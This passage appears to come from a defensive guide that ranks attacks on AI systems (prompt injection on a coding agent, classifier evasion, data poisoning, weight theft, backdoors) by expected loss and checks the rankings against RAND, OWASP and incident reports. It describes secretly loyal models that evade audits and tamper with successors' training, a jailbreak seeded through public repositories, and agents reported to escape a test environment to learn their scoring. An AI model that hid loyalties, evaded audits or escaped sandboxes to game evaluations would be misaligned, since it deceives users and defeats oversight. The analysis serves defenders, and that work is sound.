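For code execution, the calculation is 0.02 × ($20,000 × 10 + $300,000) = $10,000. Code execution ranks first because the server is the only part of the system with much to steal. Poisoning costs almost seven times as much per successful attack as output manipulation, but ranks below it because it is a tenth as likely.

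If the intruder stays for 100 days instead of 10, the expected loss rises by 0.02 × $20,000 × 90 = $36,000, to $46,000. Monitoring that would catch this intruder on day 10 instead of day 100 is therefore worth at most $36,000 a year to the shop. That figure is probably too high, because a thief might copy all the customer records on the first day and do less harm after that.

How long an attacker keeps access also affects what the shop should improve. In a 10-day intrusion, clean-up accounts for 60% of the loss, so good backups and a server that is easy to rebuild would help most. In a 100-day intrusion, clean-up is only 13% of the loss, and faster detection would save more.

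Output manipulation ranks equal to the 10-day intrusion when its daily loss reaches $3,000, since 0.5 × ($3,000 × 5 + $5,000) = $10,000. Letting the chatbot issue discount codes could raise the shop's daily loss to that level. To match a 100-day intrusion, the daily loss would have to reach $17,400. A shop that is slow to notice intruders can therefore give its chatbot more power without changing the ranking, but only because a long intrusion would cost it so much.

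### A card-fraud classifier that retrains continuously

A card company uses a classifier to approve or block payments, and continuously retrains it on recent ones.

| Attack | p | d | t | c | Loss if it succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.90 | $3,000 | 90 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Poisoning | 0.03 | $40,000 | 60 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 | $90,000 |
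| Code execution | 0.01 | $100,000 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |

Code execution drops from first to last, and evasion, a form of output manipulation, comes first. A successful intrusion still costs almost seven times as much as a successful evasion. But fraudsters are very likely to find a pattern of purchases that the classifier approves, and in this example they use it for 90 days.

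Raff and colleagues note that banks face constant attacks, so even 0.9 may be too low. If fraudsters found two new patterns a year, p would rise to 2 and the expected loss to $600,000.

Retraining makes evasion shorter, because the classifier can learn to block a pattern once cardholders report it, but it also makes poisoning easier.

If the company stopped retraining, it might avoid the whole $90,000 loss from poisoning. But evasion would then last longer, and each extra day would add 0.9 × $3,000 = $2,700 to the expected loss, cancelling the saving after about 33 days. The company would probably do better to keep retraining.

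Language models that learn from users' ratings have a similar weakness. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI systems, describes how attackers could prompt a model for slanted answers and give those answers a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on the ratings, the attackers could gradually change the model without access to any internal system.

### A coding agent with deployment credentials

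A software company's agent reads bug reports and outside code, writes changes and publishes them. To publish, it holds deployment credentials, which let it replace the software on the company's live servers.

Running commands is part of the agent's job, so prompt injection and code execution form one chain and share a single row:

**0.1 × ($200,000 × 10 + $1,000,000) = $300,000 a year**

This chain has a higher expected loss than any attack on the chatbot or the classifier.

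The company could try to make the agent harder to fool. If it halved the chance of a successful injection, the expected loss would fall to $150,000. Alternatively, it could take away the agent's credentials and have a separate system publish only the changes that a person has reviewed. If a successful injection then cost $20,000 a day for 10 days, plus $200,000 to clean up, the expected loss would be $40,000. Reviewers make mistakes, but even if one successful injection in ten got past them and did the full $3 million of damage, the expected loss would be $66,000.

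This supports Microsoft's advice to limit the damage a model can do when it misunderstands its instructions. The company loses some speed because someone has to read every change before customers get it.

The formula treats clean-up as a fixed cost, which is wrong for an agent that writes software. The longer the attacker controls the agent, the more code the company has to check. Suppose the $1 million in the example pays for reviewing 10 days of changes at $100,000 a day. Reviewing 100 days of changes would cost $10 million. The total loss would then be $30 million, whereas the formula gives $21 million.

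Banerjee and Aarne describe an extreme version of this in a hypothetical scenario set in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then adds subtle flaws to American software. When the developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell the safe code from the flawed code, so companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of infrastructure. The mechanism is plausible because replacing the agent would not remove the flaws it had already written. But the scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, and a complete rewrite is close to the worst possible outcome.

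### Why expected loss fails for a frontier developer

Suppose an attacker on a frontier developer's training cluster could cause $1 trillion of harm, and estimates of the yearly chance range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected yearly loss is then between $10 million and $1 billion. A defender could move the attack up or down the ranking by picking a different estimate of the chance, and the $1 trillion figure is also a guess.

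Past attacks can't narrow the range much. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based on detected attacks will be systematically too low. In a separate essay, Banerjee argues that sabotage is also underreported, because victims are reluctant to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it.

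An average is also the wrong measure for a loss that the company, or many people outside it, could not recover from. The card company can treat $270,000 a year as a running cost because good years offset bad ones, but good years can't offset a catastrophe for a developer.

Microsoft rejects multiplying impact by likelihood for any system used on a massive scale, because an event with a one-in-a-million chance per interaction could happen thousands of times a day. It recommends using impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response, such as manual review for rare failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

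The one-in-a-million example uses the wrong number. Multiplication gives a sensible answer if the defender uses the expected number of events a year, as with the card company's two patterns of fraud. Ranking by impact alone would put evasion last for the card company, although evasion has the largest expected loss. Microsoft's rule suits losses that an organisation could not absorb, but expected loss is the better guide for frequent losses that it can absorb.

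### RAND's five classes of attacker

A frontier developer can instead rank outcomes by how capable an attacker must be to achieve them. RAND defines five classes of attacker capability, which it calls operational capacities. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
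|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist's attempt | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate; also an insider, with fewer resources but more access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
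| OC5 | A top priority of one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

Each attacker class has a matching security level. For example, a system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop OC3 attackers. The definition of SL5 is more cautious and requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop most OC5 operations.

To rank catastrophic outcomes this way, the developer identifies the weakest class of attacker that could achieve each one against its current defences. An outcome that a criminal syndicate could achieve ranks above an equally harmful one that only a state could achieve. This still requires judgement, but the developer no longer has to invent a yearly probability.

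RAND lists 38 ways to advance a theft of model weights and scores how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker, from OC1 (the least capable) to OC5 (the most capable). Eight of them are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Code execution counts as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count. The scores assume that the victim has only basic security, so a developer with better defences can't use them unchanged.

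Budgets can also be misleading. Finding a flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but RAND notes that states stockpile tools for exploiting such flaws and reuse them. Attacking one more company may therefore add little cost.

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. A developer that wants this protection has to rank its assets by what they will be worth when those measures are in place, which may be far more than they are worth now.

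The required attacker class can also fall over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND study, argues for a national programme to reach SL5 and expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. If this prediction is right, a developer should repeat the ranking whenever attackers gain access to a much better model.

Different assets may need different levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights to the fourth level but protects its algorithmic insights, the methods that make its models better, only to the second. Insights can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The experts consulted for that report thought that several routes to them, including exposed passwords and former employees, were feasible even for OC1 attackers.

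### Stolen weights or a hidden backdoor

A developer's worst outcomes include having its model weights stolen and shipping a model with a hidden backdoor. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, and leaves out data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne cover backdoors, but say there is no set of security levels for them equivalent to RAND's.

| | Stolen weights | Hidden backdoor |
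|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Reading the weights, or rebuilding the model from its answers | Publishing poisoned web pages, or inside access for more control |
| Likely attackers | States, insiders, criminals and rivals | Mainly states and insiders |
| Reliability for the attacker | High: a complete copy works at once | Uncertain: filters or later training may remove the poison |
| Signs of the attack | Possibly a very large transfer of data | Few until the trigger appears |
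| Who is harmed | The developer, and anyone the thief uses the model against | Mainly people who use or depend on the model |
| What ends the harm | Nothing recovers the copy, though it becomes outdated | Withdrawing the model and repairing what it affected |

Stealing a model and poisoning its training data can both start with someone running code on the training cluster, but a defence against one may not stop the other. RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, and at SL4 it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days. The same limit would not stop poisoned training examples from entering. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models write gibberish would fit in a few megabytes. Some of RAND's experts called output limits very useful, while others called them ineffective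 and disruptive.

Theft gives the attacker more certain value. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens in 2024. A thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

The commercial part of that value falls quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old stolen model with an eighth of the original computing power. The danger of misuse might last much longer, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

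Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes the model less capable, which ordinary performance tests should reveal, and evaluators can find a political bias by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find than either, and the harm it does depends on how many people use the model and what they let it do.

They consider a secret loyalty the most severe long-term threat. A model with a secret loyalty works for the attacker's interests in many situations, without needing a trigger, and hides this. They judge that current models cannot yet scheme in this way but may be able to soon. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reports that people can already train simple versions into open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). These versions evade audits that look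 only at a model's answers. The two claims are compatible because a model can secretly favour someone without being able to plan on that person's behalf.

A secret loyalty could also outlast the model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which a secretly loyal model helps with AI research and tampers with the training of its successors. Withdrawing the first model would then not end the attacker's influence. These scenarios are speculative, but a developer that uses its models to build new ones has a reason to check for such tampering.

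The access an attacker needs depends on how precise the backdoor has to be. Anyone can publish poisoned text, but an outsider has little control over its effect. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories and later used it to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Their evidence comes partly from Pliny. Weakening a model's safeguards is also a much milder effect than making it loyal to a foreign state.

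Poisoning the later stages of training usually requires an insider, or an intruder with similar access, but gives the attacker more control. Banerjee and Aarne describe a method called Phantom Transfer, in which a second model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They treat direct changes to the weights as a lower priority because random or crude edits visibly reduce performance. That reasoning doesn't apply to an intruder who swaps in a carefully trained replacement, so they recommend signing each saved version of the weights and checking the signature at every stage.

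A developer defending against criminals should rank theft first. Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals to prefer ransomware or stealing weights or data, because a backdoor is technically difficult and brings in little money. Against states, the order depends on how the model is used. Theft probably still comes first if few people outside the company use the model. If the model writes software for banks and government agencies, a backdoor should rank at least as high as theft, because the attacker could reach all of them through a product they trust.

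The backdoor may also deserve more new spending than its rank suggests if the developer has already invested in preventing theft. Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity gets too little attention compared with confidentiality. They are advocates for this kind of work, but the gap in RAND's scope supports their claim.

The two attacks can overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison a model so that it gathers or leaks the developer's secrets when triggered. In that case the backdoor is a step in a theft, and the developer should rank the whole chain as one attack.

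### What moved the order

Five features of the systems account for most of the changes in rank.

| Factor | Main inputs affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | p, t | When nobody checks an action first, more attacks succeed and they take longer to notice |
| Permissions | d, c | The chatbot can only give bad answers, while the coding agent can replace live software |
| Shared users | d | One poisoned page or model affects everyone who relies on it |
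| Retraining | p, t | Outsiders can add to the training data, but the model can also learn to block new frauds |
| Reversibility | d, c | The defender can cancel some payments but can't recall copied weights |

Two of these are easy to test with the earlier figures. The shop's poisoned product page costs $1,000 a day because every customer may see the answer. If the attacker could reach only one of 1,000 daily customers, the loss would be about $1 a day, and the expected yearly loss would fall from $2,500 to about $1,000, almost all of it for clean-up. For the card company, recovering half the stolen money would reduce evasion's expected loss from $270,000 to $148,500, but evasion would still rank first.

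### Varying one input at a time

A defender can test a ranking by changing one input until two attacks tie, then checking whether the new value is plausible. For the shop's chatbot, output manipulation ties with code execution at these values.

| Input | Estimate | Value at which the attacks tie |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution: p | 0.02 | 0.0075 |
| Code execution: d | $20,000 | None; the expected loss is still $6,000 at zero |
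| Code execution: t | 10 days | None; still $6,000 at zero |
| Code execution: c | $300,000 | None; still $4,000 at zero |
| Output manipulation: successes a year | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Output manipulation: d | $500 | $3,000 |
| Output manipulation: t | 5 days | 30 days |
| Output manipulation: c | $5,000 | $17,500 |

The shop doesn't need better estimates of how much an intruder would cost, because no reduction in any one of those three inputs changes the order. The chance of an intrusion matters much more. Few small shops could say with confidence whether it is 2% or 0.75% a year, so code execution's lead is less certain than the gap between $10,000 and $3,750 suggests. The shop could improve its estimate of that chance by checking whether its server is up to date and which parts of it outsiders can reach.

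For the card company, poisoning ties with evasion if poisoning's chance of success rises from 3% to 9%, or if the company cuts the duration of an evasion from 90 days to about 23. The second change would reduce the total expected loss by about $180,000, so an attack can move to the top of the ranking without becoming more dangerous.

Changing one input at a time can miss a change in ranking that occurs when several inputs change together. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot issue discount codes. If the daily loss from output manipulation rises to $1,500, the expected loss is $6,250. If the number of successes rises to one a year instead, the expected loss is $7,500. Both are below the $10,000 for code execution. But a chatbot that issues discount codes is likely to attract more attackers as well as increase the daily loss, and with both changes the expected loss is $12,500, which is above code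 execution. The shop should therefore also recalculate the ranking with all the inputs that its planned change would affect.

On the training cluster, a developer can vary the class of attacker instead. Suppose it has reached SL3 and ranks a backdoor above theft because it believes that only a state could steal its weights. If better AI tools let a ten-person criminal group do the work of a hundred-person state operation, attackers who want money could also steal the weights, and the developer should move theft back to the top of its ranking.

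## Checking a ranking against recorded attacks

The retailer's probabilities are invented, and a real defender's first estimates may not be much better. Records of past attacks can correct some of these estimates. The records are most useful for code execution, because software flaws have public catalogue numbers and investigators know how to recognize a break-in. They are least useful for data poisoning, which a victim may never notice.

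### How few published flaws attackers use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, compares the flaws that became public between January 2025 and August 2026 with those that attackers used. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the study counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the 2026 flaws include 782 in agent orchestration frameworks such as Flowise, which connect models to tools and data, and 212 in the software that runs models and serves their replies.

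Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of the AI-related flaws. One was in LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models, and let attackers take over the host and steal API keys. Two were in Langflow, a tool similar to Flowise, and let attackers write files to the host or run code on it. Attackers used all three against the machine rather than the model, which supports ranking code execution high. Google had not seen anyone use a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet, against AI infrastructure.

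Attackers exploited only 0.23% of all software flaws published in 2026. At that rate, 1,500 flaws would include three or four exploited ones, so the AI products don't look unusually safe or dangerous, though the sample is too small to say more. Google's researchers warn in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that one attack campaign or a vendor's release schedule can skew the monthly counts.

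The 0.23% figure is the share of flaws that somebody exploited somewhere, so a defender should not use it as p in the expected-loss formula, where p is the chance that an attacker succeeds against one organisation in a year. That chance depends mostly on what the organisation runs. The retailer estimated p for code execution at 1%, and at 2.5% the attack would tie with the false returns policy. If the server ran an unpatched copy of LiteLLM that anyone on the internet could reach, p would almost certainly be higher than 2.5%.

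The quickest way for defenders to find flaws that attackers already exploit is to compare their software inventory with CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If a flaw in the catalogue affects a version they run, code execution should move up the ranking the same day. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because attackers may be using a flaw that nobody has reported.

Totals from different reports are hard to compare because the reports use different definitions of AI. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 3,127 flaws in graphics processors and other AI hardware alone, about one and a half times Google's entire count. Trend Micro's categories also overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%.

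The mix of flaws also depends on who looks for them. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI tools discovered lead to code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers using these tools on infrastructure and sensitive boundaries. The share of code-execution flaws in a catalogue could therefore rise without any change in what attackers want.

### What intruders did once inside

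Reports from incident responders are better evidence of loss. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account to use its AI models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. The attackers resell access to the models through underground shops.

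Charges on that scale could change the retailer's ranking. In the earlier figures, each successful code execution on its server cost $600,000. If the attacker also stole the key to the model and spent $100,000 a day for 10 days, the loss would rise to $1.6 million. The expected yearly loss would rise from $6,000 to $16,000, just above the $15,000 for the false policy. Capping spending on the key at $1,000 a day would reduce the expected loss to $6,100. Charges this high are the worst cases Mandiant saw, so the retailer should look up its own account's limit before using these figures.

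An attacker may be able to get a key without running code. In one of the cases, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to a model in about 24 hours. The attacker didn't need to run commands on the victim's machine, corrupt its data or manipulate an answer. Stolen access therefore needs its own row in a ranking, as stolen weights do. A defender who used the records only to reorder the existing four rows would miss it.

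Many of the other cases also involve keys. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker's server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. ITmedia's *未知の脆弱性をAIが暴き出す Googleが警告する「完全自律型サイバー攻撃時代」の幕開け*, which covers Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that criminals hid hostile code in popular packages for connecting software to AI models. They targeted these packages rather than the models themselves, and used the code to steal cloud credentials or prepare for ransomware.

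Recorded attacks also provide some evidence about persistence. Google found an attackers' server with scripts for installing webshells (small programs that let an intruder return to a web server) and for removing webshells that other attackers had planted. Intruders evidently value lasting access enough to compete for it. Attackers who exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software stole data and installed cryptominers, which use the victim's computers to earn cryptocurrency. Cryptominers earn more the longer they run, so attackers who install them have a reason to stay hidden.

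Attackers need not be people or want money. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

### Where OWASP's voters and the incidents disagreed

Practitioners' votes alone used to determine OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. In the 2026 edition, votes count for 75% and a set of 6,639 incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Its co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the project then built classifiers to process them and kept the 6,639 with enough detail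 to sort.

The order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The last column gives an approximate match with the four outcomes.

| Place | OWASP's risk | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Output manipulation, or code execution if software runs the output |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | None; several of the four can cause it |
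| 3 | Excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) | None; it makes the other attacks more costly |
| 4 | Supply chain | Code execution or data poisoning |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | None; close to stolen access |
| 7 | Misinformation | Output manipulation, if an attacker causes it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | None |
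| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a retrieval store is searched) | Data poisoning |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Code execution |

Persistence has no entry. The project leads say that once a model has tools and keeps memory between sessions, its risks belong in OWASP's separate list for agents.

The vote and the incident data differed most clearly on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection came first although few incidents involved it. Misinformation did badly in the vote but was near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The incident data had only a quarter of the weight, which limited its effect. If places were simply averaged with that weighting, a risk placed ninth in the vote and second in the incident data would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, still in the bottom half of the list. OWASP's leads intended this, since they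 did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement.

OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": companies work so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach the databases. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to keep any risk with few incidents from being moved down the ranking. Counts of blocked attempts, or of successful attacks on companies with weak defences, would be a fairer test.

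Classification could also explain some of the shortage. GitHub filed Flowise's flaw under code injection, and one database lists EchoLeak under command injection, so a defender who counted only records labelled "prompt injection" could miss both. The Flowise attack could fall under the first entry on OWASP's list, prompt injection, or the tenth, improper output handling, which is another reason to rank whole attack chains.

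Misinformation can occur without an attacker, so its high count is weaker evidence of attacks than it seems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes of misinformation. The incidents are good evidence that wrong answers do harm, so they can help a defender estimate the daily loss. But they should raise p for output manipulation only if somebody caused the wrong answer on purpose.

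Both sources of evidence moved excessive agency up to third place. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, a sponsor of the project, who calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the record match most clearly. He advises companies to limit what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, but the coding agent's figures support the same conclusion.

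OWASP's "incidents" also include an unknown number of flaws that no attacker ever used. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* calls them "real LLM-related incidents", but a vulnerability database records flaws, and attackers are known to have exploited few of them. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number but no known victim. Such a record shows that an attack is possible and that a researcher looked for it. A defender who counts these records as attacks will overestimate how often attackers succeed against the products that researchers like to study.

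### Attacks that leave no record

Databases of software flaws have no obvious category for attacks that exploit no flaw, such as the Grok theft and the companies' attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. A false returns policy would be just as hard to classify. These databases can help to rank code execution, but they provide little evidence about many forms of output manipulation and poisoning.

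Poisoning is also easy to miss, and a company that finds bad training data may not know whether someone planted it. Even the public cases are hard to count, as the dispute over the Pravda network shows.

The absence of poisoning attacks from the records is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. If the false returns policy has a 10% chance of succeeding in a year, it costs the retailer $15,000 a year on average and ranks first of the three attacks. At 2%, it costs $3,000 and ranks last. Suppose the retailer asks 50 similar shops, and none knows of such an attack in the past year.

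| | Chance of no reports if the true rate is 10% | Chance of no reports if the true rate is 2% | How strongly silence favours 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops notice and admit every attack | 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% | 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% | About 71 to 1 |
| Shops notice and admit one attack in 20 | 0.995⁵⁰ = 78% | 0.999⁵⁰ = 95% | About 1.2 to 1 |

In the first case, the retailer should move the false policy to the bottom. In the second, it has learned almost nothing. It could learn more by planting a harmless false document in its own retrieval store and timing how long employees take to find it. This would measure the detection part of t and give some idea of how many real attacks the retailer would notice.

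Surveys can capture incidents that companies never publish, so they can find a lot of poisoning even when few cases are documented. But the headline percentage may cover only the organisations that had an incident. Suppose 400 security managers answer a survey, 100 say their organisation had an AI incident, and 40 of those name poisoning. The headline figure would be 40%, but only 10% of the organisations surveyed reported poisoning. Some of those 40 may also be counting accidental bad data or spam as poisoning. A reader should check how the survey defined the term, whether respondents could choose several answers, and whether the company that paid for it sells a defence.

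Fear of poisoning also differs from experience of it. The organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 feared poisoning most, but OWASP ranked it fifth in its 2026 list. The two groups answered different questions about different systems, so the lower rank doesn't show that poisoning has become less dangerous.

Records also reflect attackers' habits, which may change slowly. Mascellino reports that edge and security appliances, the devices between a company's network and the internet, accounted for 14% of the flaws attackers exploited in 2026. Attackers know these devices well and have tools for them, but they have had much less time to learn how to make money from an agent's memory or a retrieval store. A shortage of such attacks this year is therefore poor evidence that they will stay rare next year, especially if the retailer is about to give its assistant more power.

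### What should change a ranking, and how often

New evidence should change the ranking only if it moves an input past the value at which two attacks tie, however frightening the report. The next table gives a rough guide to how much weight each kind of evidence should get.

| Evidence | Input to revise | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's own incident | d, t and c | High; measured values replace estimates |
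| Attacks on software the defender runs | p for code execution | High if outsiders can reach the software and it is unpatched |
| An incident at a similar organisation | p and d | Moderate; permissions and defences may differ |
| A researcher's working demonstration | Severity | High for what is possible, low for how often it happens |
| Untested exploit code | None yet | Low until someone confirms that it works |
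| A survey or vote | The list of attacks to consider | Low for the values in the formula |

After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that were untested and did not work, and security researchers had to check each one. An assessor who accepted a fake exploit as a working demonstration would nearly double the threat multiplier in AIVSS without justification.

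For the refund trick, the retailer's own logs are better than any public record. The retailer can use them to count how many people tried the trick, how many succeeded and how much they took. Each success costs $3,500 in the earlier figures, so a fifth success in a year would bring the loss to $17,500 and rank the trick above the false policy.

Inputs go out of date at different speeds. One group of attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. A company that checks its exposure to new flaws once a month would have been too late. As with Ruflo, patching may not end an attack that has already begun. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told users of NetScaler, another networking product under attack, to look for signs of compromise before they patched.

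Attackers' methods can change within a quarter. In early September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous attack pipeline. By mid-November it had found one group's exploit_agent, a set of AI agents that works with no human involved. It compares a program's code before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes and launches an exploit. Patches for these flaws already existed, but companies that took weeks to install them now faced a faster attacker.

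A reasonable schedule is to check exposed software against new reports of exploitation every day, preferably with an automated tool, and to recalculate the ranking every three months. The defender should also recalculate it before giving a model a new tool, a new data source or permission to act without approval. For example, raising the refund limit would require the retailer to recalculate, even if nobody had recorded an attack that month.
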